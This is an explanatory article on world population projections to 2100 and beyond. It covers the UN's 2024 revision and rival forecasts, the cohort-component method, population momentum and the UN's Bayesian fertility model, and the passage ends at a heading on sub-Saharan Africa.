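# Long-run world population projections and how reliable they have been

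## What population projections are and what the current ones say

The United Nations projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100. These are the central figures in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the twenty-eighth edition of a series that began in 1951. The Division estimates an 80 per cent probability that the population will peak this century, most likely between the mid-2060s and 2100. A decade earlier, it put the probability of a peak this century at about 30 per cent. Over that decade, fertility fell lower than the Division had expected in some of the largest countries, especially China, and slightly faster than expected in parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

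The UN normally publishes a new edition, called a revision, every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). One was therefore due in 2026, but none had appeared by late October, when the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 revision on its website as its flagship report. The UN's central projection, called the medium variant, is the median of many thousands of simulated futures, as the Pew Research Center explains.

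The world total combines countries with very different prospects. The UN Population Division estimates that 63 countries and areas, with 28 per cent of the world's people, had reached their peak population by 2024. They include China, Germany, Japan and Russia, and the Division expects their combined population to shrink by 14 per cent over the next thirty years. Another 48, including Brazil, Iran and Vietnam, should peak by 2054. The size and date of the world's peak depend mostly on the remaining 126, which hold more than half of the world's people and will probably keep growing past 2054. The Division expects this group, which includes India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, to grow by 38 per cent in thirty years. Nine of these countries and areas, including Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, would double their populations in that time.

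### The basic terms

A population projection is a calculation of future population from stated assumptions. It is also a forecast if its maker considers those assumptions the most likely. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, projected the world's population to 2300 under four development scenarios. The resulting populations, reported in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. They cannot all be forecasts, because the four scenarios cannot all be the most likely.

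Although the UN's medium variant is harder to classify as a projection or a forecast, it seems fair to judge it by how well it predicts. Our World in Data calls the UN's numbers "projections, not predictions", but the UN Population Division describes them as the most likely trends and attaches an 80 per cent probability to a peak this century. It is difficult to see how it could do that without forecasting.

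The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if the birth rates for each age in a given year applied throughout her life. The UN Population Division estimates that the world's rate was 2.25 in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year, so it doesn't describe any real generation of mothers.

Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 where few people die young. The figure is above two because slightly fewer than half of all babies are girls and because some girls die before they can have children. The economist Tom Vogl sets out the arithmetic in a review of the field; the approximation in Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, is

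r ≈ [ln(π) + ln(ℓ) + ln(TFR)] / T

Here π is the share of births that are girls, ℓ is a girl's chance of surviving to the average age of childbearing, TFR is the total fertility rate and T is the average length of a generation. The result, r, is the growth rate at which a population without migration would eventually settle if its birth and death rates at each age stayed constant. It is zero when π × ℓ × TFR equals one. With 100 girls in every 205 births and 98 per cent of girls surviving, this requires a fertility rate of 2.09. If only 80 per cent survived, the required rate would be 2.56. A single threshold of 2.1 is therefore only approximate, and it is too low for countries with high child mortality.

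If past growth has left a population with many young people, it can keep growing for decades after its fertility falls to replacement level, because the number of parents keeps rising and the number of births may rise too. Demographers call this population momentum. Vogl points out that China's fertility fell below 2.1 births per woman more than thirty years ago, but deaths there began to outnumber births only in the last few years. The UN Population Division attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the world population growth it expects by 2054, to the youth of the present population.

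Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if they faced a given year's death rates throughout their lives. The world figure was 73.3 years in 2024. It fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the worst point of the COVID-19 pandemic, then recovered. Like the total fertility rate, it describes a single year. The drop therefore overstates the average loss for babies born during the pandemic, because life expectancy is calculated as if they would face pandemic death rates until they died. Unlike the number of deaths per 1,000 people, life expectancy does not depend on how old the population is. Vogl notes that the Japanese live about 30 years longer than Nigerians, yet both countries have the same number of deaths per 1,000 people because Japan has far more old people.

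The UN's figures imply growth of 0.83 per cent in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). If that rate held, growth would be exponential, with the population doubling about every 84 years and passing 15 billion by 2100. The UN projects 10.2 billion for 2100, about a third less, because it expects the rate to keep falling, to 0.5 per cent by 2046 and below zero in the 2080s.

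### The demographic transition

The main reason to expect slower growth is the demographic transition, a pattern that demographers have found in nearly every country with usable records. Death and birth rates both fall from high to low, but death rates fall first, so the population grows fast until birth rates follow.

Sweden is the usual example because its statistical office has recorded births and deaths since 1749. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* cites research showing that, before 1800, more than a fifth of Swedish babies died before their first birthday and another fifth of the survivors died before their tenth, so more than one child in three died before age ten. The death rate began to fall around 1800, but the birth rate stayed the same until the 1860s, so the gap between them widened for sixty years.

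According to figures in Vogl, births in Sweden exceeded deaths by roughly 50,000 a year by the late nineteenth century, though heavy emigration offset part of the increase. The birth rate was by then falling too, and the gap slowly narrowed, reaching zero near the end of the twentieth century. Deaths briefly outnumbered births around the year 2000. *Sweden Population Pyramid (2026)* gives the UN's medium-variant projections for 2026 as 9.0 births per 1,000 people and a total fertility rate of 1.45, well below replacement.

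The population grows because birth rates fall later than death rates. Sweden's population would hardly have grown if its birth rate had fallen as fast as its death rate. Vogl estimates that when life expectancy rises by half, fertility must drop by about 31 per cent to keep long-run growth unchanged. The birth rate also lagged in England and Wales, where the gap between the two rates opened after 1750 and began to narrow only around the 1870s. Most countries outside Europe and its settler offshoots began these declines well into the twentieth century, and deaths fell first there too, with a few exceptions.

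Births fall after deaths do, but the reasons are less certain than the pattern itself. Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* gives three main causes: women's education and work outside the home, lower child mortality, and the rising cost of bringing up children. Vogl's review supports a more limited role for child mortality. When fewer children died, parents had fewer births but about as many surviving children as before, so something else must explain why families became smaller. Vogl also concludes that access to contraception did not by itself reduce fertility across whole populations, but that programmes persuading people to use it may have done more.

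The demographic transition is good evidence that fertility will fall in countries where it is high today, but much weaker evidence about where the decline will end. Sweden's record gave no reason to expect fertility to stop falling at 2.1 children per woman, and it fell below that level.

### The world's size and growth rate

Until 1700, the world's population grew by only about 0.04 per cent a year, which is slow enough that doubling would take more than 1,700 years. It reached 1 billion around 1805, 2 billion in 1927 and 8 billion in 2022, according to estimates in Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

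The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The site's chart, which uses the UN's 2024 revision, shows a maximum of 2.2 per cent in 1964, while the accompanying text gives 2.3 per cent in 1963; Vogl says "just over 2%". At 2.2 per cent, a population doubles in 32 years. The rate has since fallen by more than half, to 0.83 per cent in 2026. The growth was never exponential in the strict sense, because the percentage rate rose for some two centuries and has now been falling for six decades.

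The world still adds a large number of people each year, because a low growth rate now applies to a very large population. In 2025 there were about 132 million births and 63 million deaths, so the population grew by 69 million, more than six times the population of Sweden.

The UN puts the world population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, while the US Census Bureau's own estimate for that month is 8.2 billion. The UN estimated that the population passed 8 billion on 15 November 2022. The Bureau chose 26 September 2023, but said in *Global Population Estimates Vary but Trends Are Clear* (2023) that this date was unlikely to be exactly right. At recent growth rates, the population grows by about 60 million in the ten months between those dates, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. Even the starting point for projections is therefore an estimate, though its uncertainty is small compared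 with the uncertainty about 2100.

World population is estimated from many sources because nobody counts the whole world at once. For its 2024 revision, the UN Population Division drew on 1,910 censuses, 3,189 sample surveys, and records of births and deaths from 169 countries, and it says gaps and delays in such data remain a problem in many places. The U.S. Census Bureau corrects errors in the data for most countries. Where the latest data are several years old, it has to project forward to the present, according to its *World Population Day* (2026), so even the figure for today's world population is partly a projection.

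### Who makes the projections and who uses them

Few organisations regularly project the population of every country. The UN Population Division, founded in 1946, is the most widely cited. Its data go into about a quarter of the indicators that governments use to track the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets. The Division recommends using its projections for planning in areas such as social protection and the environment.

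The US Census Bureau has produced international figures since the 1960s. According to the Bureau, its *International Database* covers more than 200 countries and areas, and American government agencies and researchers use it for planning and for tracking the effects of disasters and epidemics.

IIASA works with the Wittgenstein Centre, a research collaboration in Vienna, and divides each country's population by education as well as age and sex. Its projections are part of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of scenarios that climate researchers use to estimate how many people will consume energy, farm land or live near rising seas. The central scenario, SSP2, is their shared reference case.

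The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health research centre at the University of Washington in Seattle, published its own world forecast in *The Lancet* in 2020. Individual scholars also produce world projections. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick released a paper with an unusually early projected peak, in 2056. They estimate that the world's total fertility rate has dropped to about 2.2 or lower and may fall below replacement level in 2026 for the first time in history, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work.

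| Central result | Peak size | Peak year |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau (July 2026) | 10.6 billion | 2092 |
| UN Population Division, medium variant (2024) | 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| IIASA, SSP2 (November 2026) | about 10 billion | around 2080 |
| IHME (2020) | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (August 2026) | 9.0 billion | 2056 |

IIASA gives the date of its peak in the table but not the size. Its projected fall of 58 per cent between 2100 and 2300, to 4.2 billion people, implies a population of about 10 billion in 2100, and the peak is only slightly higher. The Census Bureau's result in the table predates its new projections for 25 countries and areas, including Indonesia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the United States, which it released on 5 November 2026, as reported in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections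 Through 2100* (2026).

In all five central results, the population peaks before 2100. But the earliest and latest peaks are 36 years apart, and the highest and lowest differ by 1.6 billion people, more than the present population of India. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about how far fertility will fall and whether it will recover.

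## How a population is projected by age and sex

Two countries with equal populations and the same total fertility rate will have very different numbers of births if one of them has twice as many women in their twenties. The UN therefore projects each age and sex group separately rather than applying a growth rate to a country's total. For each of 237 countries and areas, it keeps counts of males and females at every age from 0 to 130, moves each count forward one year at a time, and then adds them up. Demographers call this the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The UN has projected countries this way since its 1963 revision, and its Population Division describes the method as the most common projection method among demographers today.

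### One step of the method

A country's total changes according to a simple balance:

P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + M

Here P(t) is the population on 1 January of year t, B and D are the births and deaths during the year, and M is net migration, meaning immigrants minus emigrants. The cohort-component method applies the same balance at each age. For people of one sex who are aged x at the start of the year, it becomes

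n(x+1, t+1) = S(x) × n(x, t) + m(x+1)

S(x) is the survival ratio, the share of the group still alive a year later, and m(x+1) is the number of net migrants aged x+1 at the end of the year. Deaths don't need a separate term because S(x) already accounts for them.

This equation covers everyone except the newborn, whose number depends on the women of childbearing age:

B = Σ F(x) × W(x)

F(x) is the birth rate of women aged x, W(x) is the average number of women of that age during the year, and the sum covers the childbearing ages, which the UN takes as 10 to 54. If a country has 500,000 women aged 30 and their birth rate is 100 per 1,000, they have 50,000 babies. Usually 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. At a ratio of 105, the 50,000 babies are about 25,600 boys and 24,400 girls. A survival ratio for newborns then gives the number alive at the end of the year. These survivors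 become the new groups of boys and girls aged 0, everyone else is a year older, and the calculation starts again.

Before its 2022 revision, the UN projected populations in five-year age groups and five-year steps. It now uses single years for both, which makes the results more detailed, but the logic is the same.

The whole step can also be written as one multiplication. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, credit this form to a 1945 paper by Leslie, after whom demographers named the Leslie matrix. It is a table of survival and birth rates that multiplies the list of age groups. In its simplest version it follows women only. With three age groups it looks like this:

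```
        | B1   B2   B3 |
    P = | S1   0    0  |
        | 0    S2   S3 |
```

The top row holds births: B1 is the number of daughters per woman in the youngest group who are born during the step and still alive at its end. The lower rows hold survival. S1 moves women from the youngest group to the middle one, S2 moves them from the middle group to the oldest, and S3 keeps survivors in the oldest group. If n is the list of age groups and m the list of net migrants, the next population is

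n(t+1) = P × n(t) + m

Demographers repeat this for as many steps as they want, with new rates in P each time.

### Population momentum

A small example shows why age structure matters so much. Take a world of 6 billion people in three age groups: 3 billion aged 0–24, 2 billion aged 25–49 and 1 billion aged 50–74. Nobody dies before 75 and everybody dies at 75. People have their children during the 25 years in which they pass from the youngest group to the middle one, and they have one child each, or two per couple. Every group therefore exactly replaces itself. Counting both sexes together, the matrix is

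```
        | 1   0   0 |
    P = | 1   0   0 |
        | 0   1   0 |
```

In the first 25 years, the 3 billion young people have 3 billion children and become the middle group. The 2 billion in the middle become the oldest group, and the 1 billion oldest die. The total is now 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 billion. In the next 25 years, 3 billion children are born and 2 billion people die, so the total rises to 9 billion. From then on, births equal deaths, so growth stops.

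The population grew by half even though fertility was at replacement from the start. Earlier generations had been smaller, so the oldest age groups were smaller than those having children. This growth, called population momentum, continued until larger generations had replaced the smaller ones in every age group.

The effect is the opposite in an old population. The table compares the young population with one that has the same total and rates but has its age groups in reverse order.

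| Years from start | Young population (0–24, 25–49, 50–74), billions | Total | Old population (0–24, 25–49, 50–74), billions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| 25 | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 75 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The old population halves even though fertility stays at replacement throughout. To keep it at 6 billion through the first 25 years, its 1 billion young people would need to have 3 billion children, or six per woman. To stop the young population from growing over the same period, its women would have to average two-thirds of a child.

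The demographer Nathan Keyfitz introduced the idea in 1971. As Feichtinger, Rau and Novák, in *On the momentum of pseudostable populations*, define it, momentum is the further growth or decline that would follow if fertility moved to replacement at once. For a population that has been growing at a steady rate, a well-known approximation is

final size ÷ present size ≈ (b × e) / √R

where b is the number of births per person per year, e is life expectancy at birth, and R is the product π × ℓ × TFR from the replacement formula, taken before fertility changes. A population that has stopped growing contains its yearly births multiplied by its life expectancy, which explains the top of the fraction. The bottom is there because births drop when fertility falls to replacement, then partly recover as larger generations reach childbearing age.

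For the world, with 132 million births among 8.2 billion people, b is about 0.016. Multiplying this by a life expectancy of 73.3 years gives 1.18. R is close to one because world fertility is already close to replacement. The formula therefore implies that the population will grow by about 1.3 to 1.5 billion more people. This is close to the UN's estimate of about 1.4 billion by 2054, though part of the agreement must be luck, since the world's population has not grown at a steady rate.

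The UN measures momentum more directly by rerunning its projection with fertility moved immediately to replacement level, death rates held constant and no migration, so any remaining change must come from the age structure. The United Nations' *The impact of population momentum on future population growth* (2017) reports an early run in which the population rose from 7.4 billion in 2015 to 8.9 billion in 2050 and then levelled off at around 9 billion. Momentum added about 1.5 billion people, or 65 per cent of the growth the UN then expected by 2050. In the 2024 revision, momentum adds no more people than before, but its share of growth is higher because the UN now expects less growth from everything else.

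For example, the UN Population Division projects that the number of potential mothers, women aged 15 to 49, will rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

Momentum makes up the largest share of population growth where fertility has already fallen. In the United Nations calculation, it accounted for most of the growth expected in Indonesia, where fertility was 2.45 children per woman, but only a small part in Niger, where fertility was above seven. Niger's population was also young, but continued high fertility would add far more people than its age structure alone.

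Japan is a real example of the old population in the table. Its fertility has been below replacement for decades, so relatively few women are of childbearing age. The United Nations expected the population to shrink for several decades even if fertility returned to 2.1 immediately and stayed there. The 2024 revision projects that Japan's population will fall from 124 million to 77 million by 2100, according to Population Connection, an American campaign group. This decline reflects continued low fertility as well as momentum.

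China's population momentum reached a high in the late 1970s and had fallen almost to zero by 2020, according to an online textbook from eCampusOntario. From now on, the country's age structure will increasingly pull its population down.

### How many of the people are already born

The method works best when most of the people it counts are already alive. Hania Zlotnik, a former director of the UN Population Division, said in a talk reported by New Security Beat that many of the people in the projection for 2050 have already been born, and that this inertia helps make projections fairly accurate.

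Roughly 70 per cent of the people who will be alive in 2050 are already alive, based on the UN's figures. Those figures imply a population of about 9.7 billion in 2050. If births continue at about 132 million a year, about 3.1 billion babies will be born between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2050, and perhaps 3 billion of them will still be alive then. The other 6.7 billion people are alive today.

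A much smaller share of the population projected for 2100 is already alive, because anyone alive now will be at least 73 by then. At 132 million births a year, about 3.4 billion people were born from 2001 to 2026. The UN Population Division expects 2.2 billion people to be aged 65 or older in the late 2070s, a little under half of the roughly 4.6 billion born in the corresponding 35 years. The survivors in 2100 will be older than that group, so two in five seems a reasonable guess for the share of the 3.4 billion still alive. That gives about 1.4 billion people, or roughly one in seven of the 10.2 billion projected. The true figure could easily be one in six or one in nine, but it can't be anywhere near 70 per cent.

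Another reason the method is much more reliable over 30 years than over 75 is that nearly all mothers until the mid-2040s will be women who are already alive. Until then, a mistake about fertility affects only the number of children projected for each woman. Later, the number of mothers is also a projection. If the projection has too many births in the 2030s, it will have too many mothers in the 2060s, and the birth rate it applies to them may also be too high.

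In the three-group world, the effect of an error in fertility grows over time. Suppose a demographer projects the young population at replacement, reaching 8, 9 and 9 billion after 25, 50 and 75 years, but people have 10 per cent fewer children than that. The true totals are then 7.7, 8.1 and 7.3 billion. The same 10 per cent error makes the projection too high by 0.3 billion after 25 years and by 1.7 billion, more than five times as much, after 75. By then the population is shrinking, while the projection shows it as level.

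A projection needs death rates to estimate how many people alive today will still be alive in 2050, and a catastrophe would make that estimate too high. But in ordinary conditions most people under 50 will survive another 25 years, and demographers can estimate the proportion who do far better than they can estimate how many children people not yet born will want.

### From summary measures to rates at each age

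The equations use a birth rate for women of each age and a death rate for each age and sex. Demographers project the total fertility rate and life expectancy, using methods that later sections cover, and then derive the birth rates from the first and the death rates from the second.

With fertility this is fairly simple. The total fertility rate is the sum of the birth rates at single ages, so it is enough to know what share of the total belongs to each age:

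F(x) = TFR × p(x), where the shares p(x) add up to one

If the total fertility rate is 2 and 6 per cent of it falls at age 28, the birth rate at that age is 0.12, or 120 births per 1,000 women. The shares change over time because women in many countries are having children later. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, proposed blending two sets of shares, one that continues the country's recent trend and one that moves towards a common pattern drawn from countries with low fertility and late childbearing. The weight shifts gradually from the first set to the second. The UN adopted this approach, but it leaves the shares unchanged in some countries, such as Italy, Spain and South Korea, where the average age at childbearing was already above 32 in 2023.

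Before this, UN analysts picked a target pattern for each country by judgement. Ševčíková and colleagues found differences between countries that were hard to explain. They noted that in East Asia, one analyst had handled Mongolia and North Korea and another had handled the rest. The choice of pattern affects population size. By the growth formula in the previous section, a population with an average generation of 25 years grows one-fifth faster than one with a generation of 30 years, if women in both have the same number of surviving daughters.

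Life expectancy takes more work, because many different sets of death rates give the same average length of life. One common solution is the Lee–Carter model, named after Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter:

log m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

m(x, t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The a(x) terms describe the usual shape of mortality by age, with high rates for infants, very low rates for children and rising rates through adult life. The single number k(t) sets the general level of mortality for the year, and b(x) determines how strongly each age responds when that level changes.

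Suppose a projection assumes a life expectancy of 80. A computer tries a value of k, calculates the death rates, and applies them to an imaginary group of newborns to find their average length of life. If the result is 78, the death rates are too high, so the computer tries a lower k and keeps narrowing the range until the result is 80. The same calculation gives the survival ratios for the next step of the projection.

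The original model holds b(x) fixed, which causes problems over long periods because, in countries where life expectancy is already high, the decline in death rates has slowed among the young and sped up among the old. Ševčíková and colleagues therefore lower b(x) at young ages and raise it at old ages as life expectancy rises. They also link the male and female rates, since separate projections can give women higher death rates than men of the same age without good reason.

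The 2024 revision used a modified Lee–Carter model for only the 25 countries with the best records. For 204 others, the UN Population Division relied on typical patterns of improvement at each level of life expectancy, and for the remaining eight it used standard tables of death rates. Much of the world's age detail therefore comes from countries with better data. This probably affects the world total less than the level of fertility does, but it particularly affects the projected number of old people.

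### Migration

Every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another. When all the national balances are added together, the migration terms sum to zero:

world(t+1) = world(t) + all births − all deaths

Migration can still change the world total indirectly, because the projection applies a country's rates to everyone living there. If a million young women move from a country with a total fertility rate of 5 to one with a rate of 1.5, and all of them live through their childbearing years, the projection will have about 3.5 million fewer births. The women will probably also live longer, which offsets a little of the reduction. But migrants don't necessarily adopt the fertility of their new country straight away, so the calculation may exaggerate the effect.

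Migration can be decisive for individual countries. The UN Population Division expects immigration to reduce population decline in 50 countries and areas, while emigration will probably help shrink the populations of 14 countries that already have ultra-low fertility.

Migration is the component that demographers find hardest to project. Records are poor, and a war or a change in the economy can reverse the flow within a few years. The UN Population Division calls any long-range assumption about migration "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". For many countries, even past migration is partly inferred. The Division carries the population forward from 1950 using births and deaths, compares the result with later censuses, and can attribute a remaining gap to migration. People whom a census missed can therefore be counted as emigrants.

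The 2024 revision was the first to use a probability model of migration for every country. In the model, a country's net migration rate tends to drift back towards its long-run average, with random disturbances. The UN Population Division ran the model 2,000 times for each country. Analysts then overrode some of the results, based on judgements about politics as much as demography. They set their own long-run rates for 32 countries, including a net loss of 0.8 people per 1,000 each year for Mexico, and assumed that two-thirds of Ukraine's recent refugees would return by 2026.

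The separate national migration results don't automatically sum to zero worldwide, so the Division spreads any surplus of migrants across countries in proportion to their populations until they do. It adds migrants at the end of each year, after births and deaths, to make this balancing easier. The projection applies their new country's birth and death rates to them from the following year.

### The rates have to come from elsewhere

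The cohort-component method does not predict future birth, death and migration rates. The UN Population Division says that it is not a complete projection method on its own, and Raftery and colleagues call the choice of future rates "the hard part", from which most of the uncertainty comes. The method also does not correct errors in the starting population count, so they carry forward into the projection.

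Suppose the three-group world again starts with 3, 2 and 1 billion people and has the same death rates, but women have a different number of children. After 75 years, the population would be 14.3 billion if women average 2.5 children and 5.2 billion if they average 1.5. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a world projection for 2100 can be only as good as its assumptions about fertility.

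## How the UN projects falling fertility

Until its 2010 revision, the UN projected fertility by choosing a final level for each country and drawing a path to it. In the 2000 revision, it set that level at 2.1 children per woman for countries with intermediate fertility (between 2.1 and 5). Most demographers had long expected the demographic transition to end at this replacement level, after which the world's population would level off.

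### From 2.1 to 1.85 and back

In March 2002 the UN Population Division proposed a lower end point for fertility, 1.85 children per woman, to a meeting of experts in New York. The United Nations' *Report of the Expert Group Meeting on Completing the Fertility Transition* gives the Division's two reasons. Fertility in China and several other countries in Asia and the Caribbean had already fallen below replacement level without stopping there. Also, social and economic conditions alone did not explain when declines began, which suggested that ideas about family size were spreading between societies and that below-replacement fertility might spread the same way.

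The experts agreed that fertility in these countries would fall below replacement, but not on how soon. Several disliked using one figure for such different countries. They also heard that the 2000 revision projected fertility to fall in nearly straight lines, whereas real declines start slowly, speed up, and then slow down again near two children per woman. The UN's present model addresses both criticisms.

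The 2002 revision was the first to project that fertility in most developing countries would fall below 2.1 children per woman. The United Nations expected this to happen in three out of four of them by 2050.

Raftery and colleagues describe the rules the UN was using by 2008. An analyst picked one of three ready-made curves for a country, followed it down to 1.85 children per woman, and held fertility there. If a country was already below 1.85, its fertility rose by 0.05 every five years until it reached 1.85. A country at 1.35 would have taken 50 years.

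The 2010 revision was the first standard revision to project every country to 2100, and the UN needed a new fertility method to do it, as the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2011) explains. A statistical model now set the path of decline. The long-run level for countries that had finished declining went back up to 2.1, and the title of the press release, the United Nations' *World Population to reach 10 billion by 2100* (2011), continued with the condition that fertility in all countries converges to replacement. (The UN Population Division now lists 2010 among the revisions that used 1.85, but the press release and the model's developers both describe a return to replacement level.)

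The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu soon objected that nothing in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore pointed to a recovery of that size, and that the assumption came mostly from European experience. Raftery and colleagues did not entirely accept the criticism, but they showed how to give each country its own long-run level. Singapore's was 1.5, while the projection for the Netherlands hardly changed. The UN has since adopted this approach.

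| Revision | Long-run fertility level |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.1 for countries with intermediate fertility |
| 2002 to 2008 | 1.85 |
| 2010 | 2.1 |
| Later revisions | a separate level for each country, averaging 1.62 in 2024 |

Where few people die young, a population with a fertility rate of 1.85 births per woman shrinks by about 12 per cent each generation, and one with a rate of 1.62 shrinks by about 23 per cent.

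### What "hierarchical" means

The new method is a Bayesian hierarchical model. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011) developed it in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* to deal with a shortage of data. Their curve for a country's fertility decline has five parameters, which they had to estimate from at most 11 five-year changes in fertility, and often fewer. With so few observations, one unusual period can give a country's curve an implausible shape. Fitting a single curve to the whole world would avoid this problem but would ignore real differences between countries.

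A hierarchical model gives each country its own parameters and uses a world distribution to describe how much those parameters vary between countries. In the Bayesian version, the world distribution provides a starting estimate for each country, which is then updated using the country's own record. The result is roughly a weighted average of the world pattern and the country's history, and a longer history gets more weight.

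A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that the fastest five-year fall averages 0.7 children across all countries, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a single observation for one country has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. One country's observations average 0.3. If it has two observations, the combined estimate is 0.51, about halfway between the country's average and the world average. If it has ten, the estimate is 0.37.

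The method therefore depends on which other countries are a good guide. Alkema and colleagues considered adding a level to the model for neighbouring countries but decided against it, because neighbours can differ greatly. For example, fertility fell quickly in Zimbabwe but began to fall only slowly in neighbouring Mozambique.

Projections for Puerto Rico, where fertility fell from 2.1 to 0.9 between 2000 and 2021, give some idea of how much the comparison group matters. Rosario Santos, Mattei and Pericchi Guerra (2023), in *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico*, ran the model once with all countries and once with only 17 low-fertility ones. The central projection for 2050 was 1.1 both times, but the 95 per cent interval widened from 0.76–1.67 with all countries to 0.56–1.77 with the 17, so the smaller group mainly made the projection less certain.

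### Before and during the decline

The model divides a country's fertility history into three phases. Phase I is the period of high fertility before the decline, often around six or seven children per woman. Fertility has begun to fall in every country, so the UN does not project this phase and only has to date its end. If a country's total fertility rate has stayed below 5.5 since 1950, the UN assumes that the decline started before then. Otherwise, it dates the start of the decline to the year when fertility peaked.

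Phase II is the decline itself. In the original version, which moves in five-year steps, fertility in the next period is

f(t+1) = f(t) − g(f(t)) + ε(t)

Here f(t) is the total fertility rate in one five-year period, g is the expected fall over the next five years, and ε(t) is a random deviation. The expected fall depends on the current level of fertility through a double logistic function, which is the difference between two S-shaped curves:

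```
               d                          d
g(f) = -------------------  -  -------------------
       1 + 9^(-2(f-L)/Δ3)      1 + 9^(-2(f-H)/Δ1)

L = Δ4 + Δ3/2
H = Δ4 + Δ3 + Δ2 + Δ1/2
```

Alkema and colleagues write the same function with exponentials and the logarithm of 9. The 9 makes each S-curve climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its height across the band of fertility that belongs to it. The five parameters are:

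- d, the largest fall that is possible in five years.
- Δ1, the width of the band in which the decline speeds up, from about a tenth of d to more than 80 per cent of it.
- Δ2, the width of the band in which the decline runs at close to full speed.
- Δ3, the width of the band in which it slows down again.
- Δ4, the level at which the expected fall has shrunk back to a tenth of d.

The four Δs add up to the fertility level at which the decline begins. L and H are only the midpoints of the slowing and accelerating bands, respectively.

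Take a country with five children per woman, and suppose for illustration that d = 0.6, Δ1 = 1.5, Δ2 = 2, Δ3 = 2 and Δ4 = 1.5. The decline then began at 7, L is 2.5 and H is 6.25. The first term of the function is 0.598 and the second is 0.015, so the expected fall is 0.58, and fertility drops from 5 to 4.42 in five years. Other points on the same curve are:

| Fertility now | Expected fall in five years |
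|---|---|
| 7 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 |

If the country follows the curve exactly, its fertility is just above 2.1 after 30 years and 1.93 after 35. Fertility keeps falling at replacement level, where the expected drop is still 0.18 over five years. This is the main change from the older projections, which brought fertility down to a chosen number and held it there.

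No country follows its curve exactly. Alkema and colleagues found that the random deviations are largest when fertility is around four or five children per woman. For the 2024 revision, the UN generated 250,000 possible curves and used them to simulate 2,000 future fertility paths for each country where fertility was still falling. The medium variant is the mean of those paths, though the 2010 revision used the median.

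### Around the long-run level

Phase III begins once a country's five-year average fertility has risen twice in a row while below two children per woman. Twenty countries met this test in the data Alkema and colleagues used, and 39 had met it by 2023, including France, Germany, Japan and the United States. A country that has not met it, such as South Korea, stays in Phase II, and each of its simulated paths enters Phase III at a different time and fertility level. Only countries where fertility has already risen can meet the test, which matters for the debate about whether very low fertility recovers.

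In Phase III, fertility drifts towards a long-run level:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ × (f(t) − μ) + ε(t)

μ is the long-run level, and ρ, the persistence, is the share of the gap between fertility and μ that remains after one step. At ρ = 1 the gap would never close on average, while at ρ = 0 it would close in a single step. ε(t) is again a random deviation. When Raftery and colleagues fitted the first version to 21 countries, with μ fixed at 2.1, they estimated ρ at 0.89 per five years and the standard deviation of ε at 0.10.

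Consider a country at 0.75, again with illustrative values: a long-run level of 1.8 and a persistence of 0.9 per five-year step. It starts 1.05 below its long-run level. After one step the gap is 0.945, so fertility is 0.855. Seventy-five years are 15 steps, which gives

1.8 − 1.05 × 0.9^15 = 1.8 − 0.22 = 1.58

| Years from start | Expected fertility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 1.43 |
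| 75 | 1.58 |

Even with a fairly optimistic long-run level, the country's fertility stays below 1.2 for the first 25 years and is still below 1.6 after 75 years. This produces smaller generations of mothers, which hold the population down well beyond that period. If the random deviations have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 95 per cent of paths would lie between 1.1 and 2.0 after 75 years, even if μ and ρ were known exactly.

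Neither parameter is known exactly, and μ, a country's long-run fertility level, is the harder to estimate. The UN estimates it from the country's own record and from the other countries in Phase III. It caps the world average of these levels at 2.1 and doesn't let any simulated path fall below 0.5. Raftery and colleagues chose the upper limit because critics had only ever said that 2.1 was too high. That limit probably makes little difference now. In 2014 their estimates of the world average almost ruled out anything below 1.6. In the 2024 revision, the average for the 39 countries in 2100 is 1.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85. This isn't quite the same measure, but it is close to the bottom of the range considered plausible in 2014.

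### The pace of decline in sub-Saharan Africa

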